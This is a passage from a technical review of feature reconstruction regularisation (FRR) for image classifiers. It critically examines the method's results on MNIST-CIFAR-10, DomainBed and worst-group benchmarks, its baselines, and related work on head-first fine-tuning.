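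Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse in ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs without data augmentation. The ResNet-18 backbones for MNIST-CIFAR-10 were also trained without augmentation, for 500 epochs, so at least the digit features had probably nearly collapsed before FRR-L began.

Whether collapse is harmful in itself is disputed. Papyan and colleagues associated it with better generalisation and robustness. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it occurs on training data but not on test data, and that networks with more of it can have worse last-layer features for other tasks. They measure it with the ratio

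E‖f(x) − μ_y‖² / E‖μ_c − μ‖²,

where μ_y is the mean of the picture's own class, μ_c runs over all the class means, and μ is their average. The ratio is 1/12 for the toy features and zero after a complete collapse. In their experiments, larger training sets led to less collapse on training data and more on test data, so it is best to track the ratio on both during fine-tuning.

### FRR-FLFT step by step

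FRR-FLFT starts from the head W and decoder φ that FRR-L produced and trains only the backbone:

```
W, φ ← head and decoder from FRR-L     (both stay fixed)
f ← ERM backbone
for each batch of pictures X with labels Y:
    F ← f(X)               features
    Z ← F W                logits
    R ← Z φᵀ               reconstructed features
    loss ← cross_entropy(Z, Y) + λ_FT · (average norm of the rows of F − R)
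    take one gradient step on f only
keep f and W, discard φ
```

Gradients reach the backbone through both F and R. The weight λ_FT is separate from the weight for FRR-L, although Addepalli and colleagues searched the same range for both on DomainBed. They trained the backbone for 5,000 steps on that benchmark, or 10,000 for DomainNet.

Freezing the head prevents some failures during fine-tuning. The head's weights can no longer shift back to colour, and they cannot grow to compensate for smaller features, so shrinking the features shrinks the logits and raises the cross-entropy. Addepalli and colleagues make the stronger claim that freezing ensures the features do not collapse to a degenerate solution.

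The toy data provide a counterexample. The balanced head has weights (0.5, 0.5, 1), and its decoder multiplies the logit by 0.5. If the backbone overwrites shape with colour while the head and decoder stay fixed, the average reconstruction error falls from 0.17 to zero and the average cross-entropy rises by only 0.009. The overwritten features therefore give a lower total loss for any λ_FT above about 0.05. Gradient descent may not get that far in a short run from a backbone that already encodes shape, but the objective does not prevent it.

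The decoder's reconstructions span at most k dimensions, so fine-tuning with this penalty always pushes the features towards fewer dimensions. Whether this helps depends on which information the features keep.

### The MNIST-CIFAR-10 experiment

In MNIST-CIFAR-10, the digit and the photograph always predict the same label, and each has its own ResNet-18 backbone. The test for the fine-tuning runs, as for FRR-L, averages the digit features so that only the photograph can distinguish the classes.

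The original ERM network scored 51.9% on this test. Addepalli and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs in four ways, starting from either the retrained cross-entropy head or the FRR-L head. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy from the photograph features over five runs.

| Fine-tuning | From the cross-entropy head | From the FRR-L head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 ± 0.1 | 59.1 ± 0.4 |
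| Cross-entropy, all layers | 53.3 ± 0.3 | 61.8 ± 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, head frozen | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 63.7 ± 0.6 |
| FRR, all layers | 54.1 ± 0.4 | 62.1 ± 0.4 |
| FRR, head frozen (FRR-FLFT) | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 68.1 ± 1.0 |

FRR-L followed by FRR-FLFT is the best combination, with accuracy 16.2 points above ERM. About half of the gain over FRR-L alone comes from ordinary training, since cross-entropy with the head frozen raises accuracy by 4.6 points and the reconstruction term adds another 4.4. Reports of gains from FRR-FLFT should therefore include the cross-entropy run as a baseline.

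The reconstruction term makes little difference unless the head is frozen. When all layers can change, it improves on cross-entropy fine-tuning by 0.8 points from one starting point and 0.4 from the other. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned network still relies on simple features, possibly because the backbone loses some of the complex ones. The backbone may instead keep them while the head gives them less weight. A shuffled-digit probe on this network would distinguish the two explanations, but they ran it only on the original ERM backbone and the final FRR-FLFT one.

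The probe's accuracy from the photograph features rose from 65.1% on the ERM backbone to 77.4% on the FRR-FLFT backbone, so fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the 88.5% ceiling. This is stronger evidence than the head's 68.1%, because it shows that the photograph features themselves improved. The frozen head improved less than the probe did, and the gap between them grew from 6 points after FRR-L to 9 after FRR-FLFT. A second round of FRR-L on the new backbone would therefore be worth trying.

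The digits did not become less important. With the photograph features averaged instead, accuracy was 96.8% after FRR-L and 99.5% after FRR-FLFT. The classifier got better at using each part alone, but these results don't show what it does when the digit and photograph conflict. It might still follow the digit nearly every time.

### What separate backbones make easier

The backbone that processes the photograph never receives the digit, so fine-tuning cannot overwrite its features with copies of digit information. This probably explains much of FRR-FLFT's success here.

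During training, each digit appears with a photograph from the same class, and the two have nothing else in common. For the reconstruction error to be zero, the same ten logits must determine both halves of the feature vector. If each half of the decoder has full rank, this is possible only when both halves depend on the class alone. The photograph's backbone can meet that condition only by recognising what is in the photograph, so the penalty pushes it to tell cars from trucks. Cross-entropy hardly does this once the digits are enough to classify nearly every training example correctly.

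Perfect reconstruction would then mean complete neural collapse, but this would be harmless for this task because the photograph features would still identify the class. In an ordinary network with one backbone, the units that used to encode the photograph could instead reduce the penalty by encoding the digit, and the decoder could reconstruct these collapsed features just as well.

The design also helps by reserving half of the features for the photograph, so copies of the digit cannot displace them. Because the experimenter knows which features belong to which part, averaging the digit features works as a test. When a bird and its background are in one picture, the features are not divided this way, and some may respond to both.

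### Training the head before the backbone

Addepalli and colleagues took the order of steps from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which explains why it is risky to fine-tune a good backbone together with an untrained head. Early in training the head is wrong, and the backbone changes to compensate. These changes mostly affect the features of inputs like the training data, so the features of other inputs no longer match the head.

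A network with two inputs and one feature shows the effect. Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is also x₁ + x₂, so the head only needs to learn a weight of 1. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Training the head alone gives the right weight and correct predictions everywhere. Training both layers with very small steps, starting from a head weight of zero, gives a feature of 1.27x₁ + x₂ and a head weight of 0.79. The prediction is then x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training data but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21%.

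Kumar and colleagues compared three procedures on ten distribution shifts, using backbones pretrained on large datasets:

| Procedure | Accuracy on training distribution | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers from a new head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then fine-tune all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning from a new head reached only 61.3% OOD accuracy, against 67.1% for training the head alone, even when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen using OOD test data. On one dataset, training the head first reduced the average movement of the features about twentyfold. In the paper's linear model, if the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning from the trained head provably keeps the OOD error at zero, while fine-tuning from a random head never reaches zero. The result for the trained head is modest, because with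 perfect features that head has no error to correct.

Freezing the backbone is not always a safe default, because its advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker backbone, or a test set very close to the training data, fine-tuning did better than training the head alone. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking to the table on its own set of image domains. Of seven strategies, training only the head gave the lowest OOD accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, at 73%.

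Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, added a second reason why training the head first protects the features. In their approximation, one step of fine-tuning changes the features in proportion to the size of the head's weights and to the remaining prediction error, while the resulting change in the logits grows with the square of those weights. Doubling the weights therefore halves the feature change needed for a given change in the logits. Training the head with cross-entropy enlarges its weights considerably and also reduces the prediction error. Experiments with a Transformer on several language datasets were consistent with this account. The larger weights can make the predicted probabilities less accurate, which Tomihari and Sato corrected by rescaling the logits.

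This protection does not fully extend to FRR-FLFT. Cross-entropy gradients shrink as predictions improve, but the gradient of the maximum norm does not shrink with the reconstruction error, nor does it depend on whether the prediction is correct. When nearly all training images are already classified correctly, the reconstruction term may therefore cause most of the change in the features. This can be useful, as on MNIST-CIFAR-10, but it makes the choice of λ_FT and learning rate more important than in ordinary fine-tuning.

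### When the simple cue never fails

Training the head before fine-tuning does not cure simplicity bias. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, training the head with cross-entropy and then fine-tuning gained only about a point. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) studied the same kind of data with a single backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They varied how often the digit agreed with the photograph in training. For the test, they paired digits at random with photographs from a different dataset.

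| Agreement in training | Head only | Fine-tuning from a new head | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 84.2% |
| 99% | 78.6% | 36.3% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 77.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% |

Training the head first avoids most of the damage. Fine-tuning after that gains 5 points when 5% of training pictures break the correlation, but loses 1.5 points when none do. With separate backbones and an FRR-L head, ordinary fine-tuning gained 2.6 points even though the digit always predicted the label in training. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differ in pretraining and in how they test the classifier, but it fits the idea that a shared backbone makes the complex feature easier to lose.

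Trivedi and colleagues then tried to reduce simplicity bias during head training. One method, uncertainty-driven perturbation, trains the head on feature vectors shifted slightly in the direction that makes the classifier least certain. Another, virtual adversarial training, penalises the head when small shifts in the features change its predictions. A third averages the weights of several heads. After ordinary fine-tuning, these heads scored at least 2 points higher with random digits than a head trained in the usual way.

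When they applied the same perturbations only during fine-tuning, the results were worse, by up to 4 points for the uncertainty-driven kind. They argue that this is too late, because a head that ignores the complex features passes no gradient back to them. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the features supports this. It is W(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so a feature with no weight in W gets no gradient.

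With FRR, by contrast, each feature has its own reconstruction error, which can give it a gradient even if the head ignores the feature. Addepalli and colleagues' results show that this makes a late start less harmful, though still worse than an early one. Using FRR only in fine-tuning gave 60.0%. Using it only in head training, followed by cross-entropy fine-tuning, gave 63.7% when the head was frozen during fine-tuning and 61.8% when it wasn't. Using FRR in both steps gave 68.1%, so the two uses complement each other.

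Trivedi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked well only if the network stayed close to the solution from head training. On DomainNet, after training the head, they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the rate for fine-tuning from a new head, and froze the batch-normalisation layers. Their perturbation methods helped much less on real datasets than on the paired images. On Living17, a set of animal photographs, the gains were negligible.

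### Does head-first training prevent the damage or delay it?

More recent work is divided. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies networks that many clients train together and then adapt to their own data. When a client trained the head first, the adapted network's features stayed closer to those of the shared network, and its accuracy across all clients was steadier. This held even when comparing networks with the same loss on the client's own data.

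Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, argue that training the head first only delays the distortion of existing features. They analyse a small network that already has all but one of the features it needs. Training the head first gives the existing features the wrong weights, because those weights have to compensate for the missing feature. Once fine-tuning adds that feature, the head readjusts and the old features shift with it. In a simulation with 20 old features and one new one, training the head first ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning.

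Two alternatives preserved the old features much better. One was to train the head much faster than the backbone, so that the head readjusts instead of the backbone. The other was to penalise the squared distance between the backbone's weights and their pretrained values. Both reached a lower test loss but needed many more epochs.

The fast head is a poor match for FRR-FLFT. Boursier and Flammarion assume that every feature is relevant, whereas a fast head on data with a perfect spurious cue could quickly return to that cue. Freezing the head does have a drawback by their argument, because the backbone then has to compensate for any mistake in the head's weights. Unlike the fast head, the distance penalty does not conflict with FRR and could be added to the backbone's loss. It would penalise overwriting shape with colour, but too strong a penalty would also prevent the kind of improvement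 that raised the probe's score from 65.1% to 77.4%. Running the probe after fine-tuning with several penalty strengths would show where that happens.

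## Judging the gain on unseen domains

The colour in Coloured MNIST and the digit in MNIST-CIFAR-10 are shortcuts that researchers planted in the data. Addepalli and colleagues also tested FRR on DomainBed, an established benchmark of real images with no planted shortcut, where ERM is hard to beat.

### How DomainBed works

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, created DomainBed because earlier papers on unseen domains had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. Most later work, including the FRR paper, uses the five DomainBed datasets of real images and leaves out two made from handwritten digits. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, list their sizes:

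| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras in four places | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

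Researchers leave out each domain in turn, train on the others, test on the one left out, and average the accuracies. They hold back 20% of each training domain as validation data and keep the settings that do best on it, so the test domain doesn't influence the choice. DomainBed also offers an "oracle" option that chooses settings with data from the test domain, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods.

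*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared eight methods with ERM. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. None of the eight methods beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point.

DomainBed is only an indirect test of reliance on spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the five real-image datasets, a new domain changes what the pictures look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut that works in every domain without lowering its score, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier uses more features.

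### FRR's scores

Addepalli and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They tried eight random settings for each left-out domain and averaged the results over five random seeds. "Full FRR" in the table means FRR-L followed by FRR-FLFT, which together add 8,000 training steps after ERM, or 15,000 on DomainNet. SWAD, Cha and colleagues' method, averages a network's weights over part of its training.

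| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| FRR-L | 85.7 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| Full FRR | 87.5 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 54.1 | 45.1 | 66.8 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD + FRR | 89.2 | 80.0 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 67.9 |

Full FRR averages 3.5 points above ERM, a large gain for this benchmark, and retraining the head accounts for 2.4 of those points. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averages 64.5 in the same comparison. Unlike FRR, CORAL needs a domain label for each training picture.

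The gain varies across datasets. On VLCS, FRR-L is 0.9 points worse than ERM, and fine-tuning the backbone only raises it to ERM's level. TerraIncognita accounts for almost half of full FRR's average gain and more than 60% of FRR-L's.

Nearly all of the improvement on TerraIncognita came from the head, which there is some reason to expect with wildlife-camera images. In *DAFT*, Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on iWildCam, another wildlife-camera dataset, and found that it was about 50% accurate in an unseen domain. Refitting only the last layer on a mixture of old and new domains raised this to 67.1%, while accuracy on the old domains fell by only two points. The backbone had evidently learned features that the original head was not using well.

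But TerraIncognita scores also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, ERM's accuracy on TerraIncognita rose from 47.2% to 52.7%, close to FRR-L's 53.7%, with no change to the loss. A lucky choice among eight settings could therefore matter more on this dataset than on the others, where choosing settings with test data gained ERM at most 1.4 points. I don't take the similar scores as a sign that Addepalli and colleagues used test data.

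### Which ERM result to compare with

The appendix of the FRR paper contains a second set of ERM results, from Cha and colleagues, with a higher average of 64.2. They reran ERM with a smaller range of settings and, on DomainNet, with 15,000 training steps instead of 5,000. They found that 5,000 steps, which cover this large dataset less than twice, were too few for training to converge. The rerun raised ERM's accuracy on DomainNet from 40.9% to 44.0%.

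| Dataset | Rerun ERM | Full FRR, gain over first ERM | Full FRR, gain over rerun | FRR-L, gain over rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 64.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The stronger baseline reduces full FRR's gain by about a quarter and FRR-L's by more than a third. Without TerraIncognita, FRR-L is less than half a point better than the rerun ERM. On DomainNet, by far the largest dataset, the stronger baseline removes three quarters of the gain, although Addepalli and colleagues cite the larger datasets as evidence that FRR scales well.

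The rerun is the fairer comparison on DomainNet, because full FRR also trains for much longer than 5,000 steps. The choice of comparison matters less on the other four datasets, where the rerun is better on two and worse on two.

Neither baseline shows how accurate the ERM networks were before FRR changed them. The ERM averages in the paper's main table match, to the decimal, the older published results that Cha and colleagues reprint for all five datasets, so Addepalli and colleagues probably copied them from earlier work. If their own ERM networks were more accurate than these averages, the apparent gain from FRR includes the difference.

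Such differences are common. For a ResNet-50 on these five datasets, ERM averages 62.6 in Nasery and colleagues' paper, 63.8 in the first version of the DomainBed paper and 64.2 in the rerun. Nasery and colleagues chose settings by leaving out one training domain at a time, which probably partly explains their lower figure. According to *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), another cause is that the published DomainBed code, run with its own random seeds, drew different settings from those behind the published results and so did not reproduce them. Because these ERM results differ by up to 1.6 points, a gain of two or three points needs to be measured against a baseline from the same experiment.

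### Did a control match the extra training?

The FRR paper includes no DomainBed result for a network trained for the same additional steps without the reconstruction term. If the ERM stage lasted the usual 5,000 steps, full FRR trained for 13,000 steps in total on the four smaller datasets and 20,000 on DomainNet, although 3,000 to 5,000 of these steps updated only the head.

The missing control matters most on DomainNet, where longer training alone improved ERM by 3.1 points. It probably matters less on PACS, where Cha and colleagues found that ERM reached its best validation accuracy in fewer than six passes through the data (about 500 steps) and then fluctuated. Longer training would be unlikely to add two or three points there.

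FRR's order of training could help even with cross-entropy alone. It did on MNIST-CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy accounted for about half of the second stage's gain. On DomainBed, full FRR scores 1.1 points higher than FRR-L on average. If the split there were similar, the reconstruction term would account for about half a point of that gain.

The decoder ablation partly controls for the first stage. It retrained only the head each time, yet TerraIncognita accuracy was 4.3 points lower with a tied decoder than with a free one. Retraining the head therefore cannot fully explain the TerraIncognita gain, unless the random search happened to find better settings for the free decoder.

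A proper control would take little compute by DomainBed's standards. It would start from the same ERM network, use cross-entropy in both stages with the same numbers of steps, and try the same number of random settings. Reporting the difference for each seed would also remove most of the variation from the starting network.

### Combining FRR with weight averaging

SWAD averages the network's weights from every training step, beginning when the validation loss stops improving and ending when it has clearly begun to rise. It adds no term to the training loss. Cha and colleagues argue that the averaged weights lie near the middle of a flat region, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss, while ERM tends to stop near the region's edge.

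SWAD averages 66.9 and full FRR 66.8, but SWAD needs no decoder and no second or third stage of training. SWAD is better on every dataset except TerraIncognita, where full FRR leads by 4.1 points. Someone who wants only a better DomainBed-style score should therefore try weight averaging first.

Combining FRR with SWAD gives an average of 67.9, one point above SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues gained 0.4 points by adding CORAL to SWAD. FRR again helps most on TerraIncognita, where it adds 3.2 points to SWAD's score. It adds 1.1 on PACS and 0.9 on VLCS, but loses 0.3 each on OfficeHome and DomainNet.

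The TerraIncognita figure is slightly too high. The appendix gives SWAD+FRR's accuracy for each camera location, and the four numbers average 52.8, not 53.2. That reduces the gain there to 2.8 points and the overall average to 67.7. The improvement is at least consistent across the cameras:

| Camera location | SWAD | SWAD + FRR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 55.4 | 60.1 | 4.7 |
| L38 | 44.9 | 47.9 | 3.0 |
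| L43 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 1.1 |
| L46 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 2.4 |

The same appendix contains a worse inconsistency. SMA, another weight-averaging method, scores 46.0 on DomainNet and 87.5 on PACS in the main table, but 60 and 95.5 in the appendix. At least one set of numbers must be wrong. None of FRR's gains depends on the SMA results, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with small differences elsewhere in these tables.

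FRR improves SWAD on the three datasets with 5, 7 and 10 classes and slightly harms it on the two with 65 and 345. This would be expected if the reconstruction term matters most when there are few logits. I wouldn't put much weight on the pattern, because it doesn't hold without SWAD. In that case, full FRR gains 2.9 points over the first ERM baseline on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, and only 0.1 on VLCS, which has 5.

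### Combining FRR with adversarial fine-tuning and distillation

DAFT comes from four of the five inventors of FRR and, like FRR, assumes that the last layer combines good features badly. It first trains a large "teacher" network, a ResNet-152, with ERM, then freezes the backbone and retrains the head on slightly altered pictures. Each alteration is chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. These alterations are meant to disturb spurious features like colour more than core features like shape, so that the head learns to rely less on the spurious ones.

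The second half of DAFT is distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for all the classes. An extra loss term keeps the teacher's probabilities stable when an image changes slightly, because otherwise the student learns little from the probabilities of the wrong classes. When the retrained teacher misclassifies a training image, the student learns from the original ERM teacher instead.

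With a ResNet-50 as the student, the averages over the five datasets were 62.6 for ERM, 64.5 for ordinary distillation from an ERM-trained ResNet-152 and 66.9 for DAFT. So a little under half of DAFT's 4.3-point gain over ERM comes from having a larger teacher.

Adversarial retraining of the head is the part most like FRR-L. Averaged over PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, it raised a ResNet-152 from 78.4 to 79.9 and a ResNet-101 from 76.5 to 77.9. FRR-L's average on the same three datasets is only 0.4 points above the first ERM baseline. The networks and the ways of choosing settings differ, so this doesn't show that the adversarial method is better, but it would be a natural method to compare with FRR-L in a replication.

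Netrapalli's 2023 slides list a combination of FRR and DAFT at 68.4, the highest DomainBed average reported for any version of FRR. The slides do not break this figure down by dataset or describe the set-up. They also list "FRR" at 67.9, which is the paper's figure for SWAD+FRR, so the combined method may also include SWAD's weight averaging. If it does, DAFT added half a point, possibly using a teacher three times as deep as the student.

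### Replications and the state of the benchmark

There appears to be no independent replication of FRR's DomainBed results and no public code for the method. The paper by Addepalli and colleagues passed peer review at ICLR, but reviewers seldom rerun experiments of this size. The figures above are from the October 2022 version, and the conference version may have corrected some of them. Citations of FRR in later papers, such as *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024), don't confirm its results.

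Researchers still use DomainBed in much the same way in 2026. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the standard procedure for testing and choosing models. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) also uses a ResNet-50, training for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on the other datasets. With that longer schedule, the right ERM baseline on DomainNet is closer to 44.0 than to 40.9.

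Other set-ups give very different scores. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes the backbone so that any difference between methods comes from their objectives. In this set-up, ERM scores 62.2 on PACS, more than 20 points below its usual result. The same design would suit a replication of FRR-L, but with an ERM-trained backbone instead.

Averages can also hide large differences between domains. On DomainNet, SWAD+FRR classifies 66.2% of photographs correctly but 14.8% of quick drawings. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across test domains alongside the average for this reason. The FRR paper gives per-domain results only for SWAD+FRR, so readers can't tell whether FRR without weight averaging improved accuracy at all four TerraIncognita cameras or mainly at one.

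According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most earlier gains in domain generalisation came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. *ERM++* (2023) shows that the standard ERM baseline was also too weak. With better-tuned training length, starting weights and regularisation, ERM matched or beat more complicated methods. FRR's advantage over a baseline tuned this carefully is unknown.

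The benchmark datasets also have problems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label some. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within a benchmark are not well separated. CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, does well on these benchmarks without training on the task, perhaps because it saw similar pictures in pretraining. The benchmarks may therefore be too easy to show whether a method like FRR helps a large modern model.

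Pretraining could also affect the ResNet-50 results. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that a backbone pretrained on ImageNet with labels may already contain information about the test domains. With such backbones, training only the head did better on unseen domains than fine-tuning the whole network, but this advantage disappeared when pretraining used no labels. Part of FRR-L's gain may also come from the ImageNet labels, and repeating the experiment with a backbone pretrained without labels would show how much.

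## Judging the gain on the worst group

There is little direct evidence of how FRR affects the worst group. Addepalli and colleagues (2022) report no worst-group accuracy and do not test FRR on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments. The closest indirect evidence comes from six later papers, none of which cites FRR.

The Coloured MNIST experiment allows a rough estimate of the gain on the worst group. FRR-L raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 59.1% to 64.9%. If half of those colours pointed to the right digit, and the network classified all of these pictures correctly both with and without FRR-L, then its accuracy on the other half would have risen from 18% to 30%. That is a clear improvement, but the network would still be wrong on most pictures with a misleading colour.

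### When the spurious feature points the wrong way

FRR balances features and does not remove the spurious one. In the toy data, a black swan has a colour of −1 + u and a shape of 1 + v, where u and v are noise between −0.5 and 0.5. If the head gives colour r times as much weight as shape, the swan's score is proportional to

(1 − r) + ru + v.

As before, on black swans, equal weights do no better than guessing, the max-margin classifier's 5:1 weights always fail, and a head that uses shape alone is always right. The table also includes some ratios in between.

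| Colour : shape | Accuracy, colour neutral | Accuracy, colour points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 : 1 | 83% | 0% |
| 1 : 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 : 2 | 100% | 94% |
| 1 : 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Shape only | 100% | 100% |

Moving from 5:1 to 3:1 adds 13 points when colour is neutral but none when it is misleading. A gain on DomainBed could also come from cues that have become neutral, since a new domain may make a cue useless without reversing it.

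To classify every black swan correctly, the head must weight shape at least three times as heavily as colour. FRR does not push the ratio past 1:1, because its penalty treats the two features alike. With less noise, a smaller preference for shape is enough (11:9 if the noise stays within ±0.1), but there is also less variation for FRR to act on. A few black swans in the training set could raise the ratio further, because a head with equal weights misclassifies about half of them and the cross-entropy term penalises those errors.

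Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that extends this reasoning to many features. In the usual case, where the minority groups do worst, it is

worst-group error = Φ((S − C) / 2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. S measures how far the head's score moves, relative to its spread, when the spurious attribute changes and the class stays the same. C measures how far it moves when the class changes and the attribute stays the same. If the toy data had Gaussian noise, equal weights would make S equal to C, so the error would be Φ(0), or 50%, at any noise level. FRR can bring S down towards C, but the error falls below 50% only when S is smaller than C.

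### Balanced classes are the baseline to beat

ERM is a weak baseline for worst-group accuracy, because simple changes to the data used to train the last layer improve on it without group labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on half of each benchmark's validation set. They did this with the data unbalanced, with equal numbers from each class, and with equal numbers from each group, which is their version of Deep Feature Reweighting. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

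| Dataset | Class-balanced ERM | New head, no balancing | New head, classes balanced | New head, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On average, the class-balanced head reached 94% of the group-balanced head's accuracy, and the unbalanced head reached 76%. Balancing the classes helps on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training pictures but would make up 2.9% of a class-balanced batch. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

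The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks, because the validation set shows each kind of bird about equally often on land and on water. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups, so a method that retrains its head on those images benefits from group information even if it uses no group labels.

The baseline FRR-L has to beat should therefore be a class-balanced head. The reconstruction term also needs balancing, because it averages the error over all pictures. On CelebA, 99% of the pictures show people other than blond men, so the head can reconstruct the features of blond men badly and barely raise the average error.

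Even a few examples from the worst group help a great deal. LaBonte and colleagues started with equal groups and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. Across the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples provided 67% of the gain over ERM. On CelebA, that quarter is 23 blond men in a set of 368 pictures. The head can learn from these examples which feature fails, but the reconstruction term does not use that information.

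### Why retraining the head helps

LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on 95% of the data and retrained its head on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes both times. This "free lunch", as they called it, beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17% on three of the benchmarks, but did worse on MultiNLI. They could not explain the gain, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance. If retraining a head itself helps the worst group, FRR-L might benefit too.

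In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested a possible explanation based on neural collapse. Each class's features might collapse to a mean that mostly reflects the majority group, which would bias the ERM head. Held-out features would not have collapsed, so a new head trained on them could approach a fairer max-margin solution.

The evidence went against this explanation. The ratio of within-class to between-class variation did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The ratio on the training data was also within a factor of ten of the ratio on held-out data. The new heads approached the max-margin solution slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

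Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the network and the new head, while keeping the amount of data constant. From these runs they concluded that a new head needs better-balanced data to beat the old one. The new head's worst-group accuracy also correlated with that of an ERM network trained at the same ratio, at above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and about 0.74 on CelebA.

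Hill and colleagues trace much of the "free lunch" to a poor baseline. The original experiments balanced classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can sharply lower worst-group accuracy when the whole network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining only the head avoids this drop. A few combinations of balancing methods still beat every ERM network, and Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples chosen may matter in those cases.

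For FRR-L, this means that retraining alone does not improve performance on the worst group, so any gain must come from the reconstruction term. Hill and colleagues expect a group-balanced head to be about the best that last-layer retraining can do without group labels. Their experiments vary the balance of the data and the weights on examples, but none adds a term like FRR's, so they don't show how close FRR-L could get to that limit.

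The neural collapse result is mildly encouraging for FRR, which needs features that vary within each class. But for the ResNet-50, Hill and colleagues apparently took the features before the network averages them over the picture, since they measured 100,352 numbers per picture, 49 times the 2,048 features that enter the head. The averaged features could vary less, so anyone applying FRR should measure those directly.

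### Using the network's mistakes as group labels

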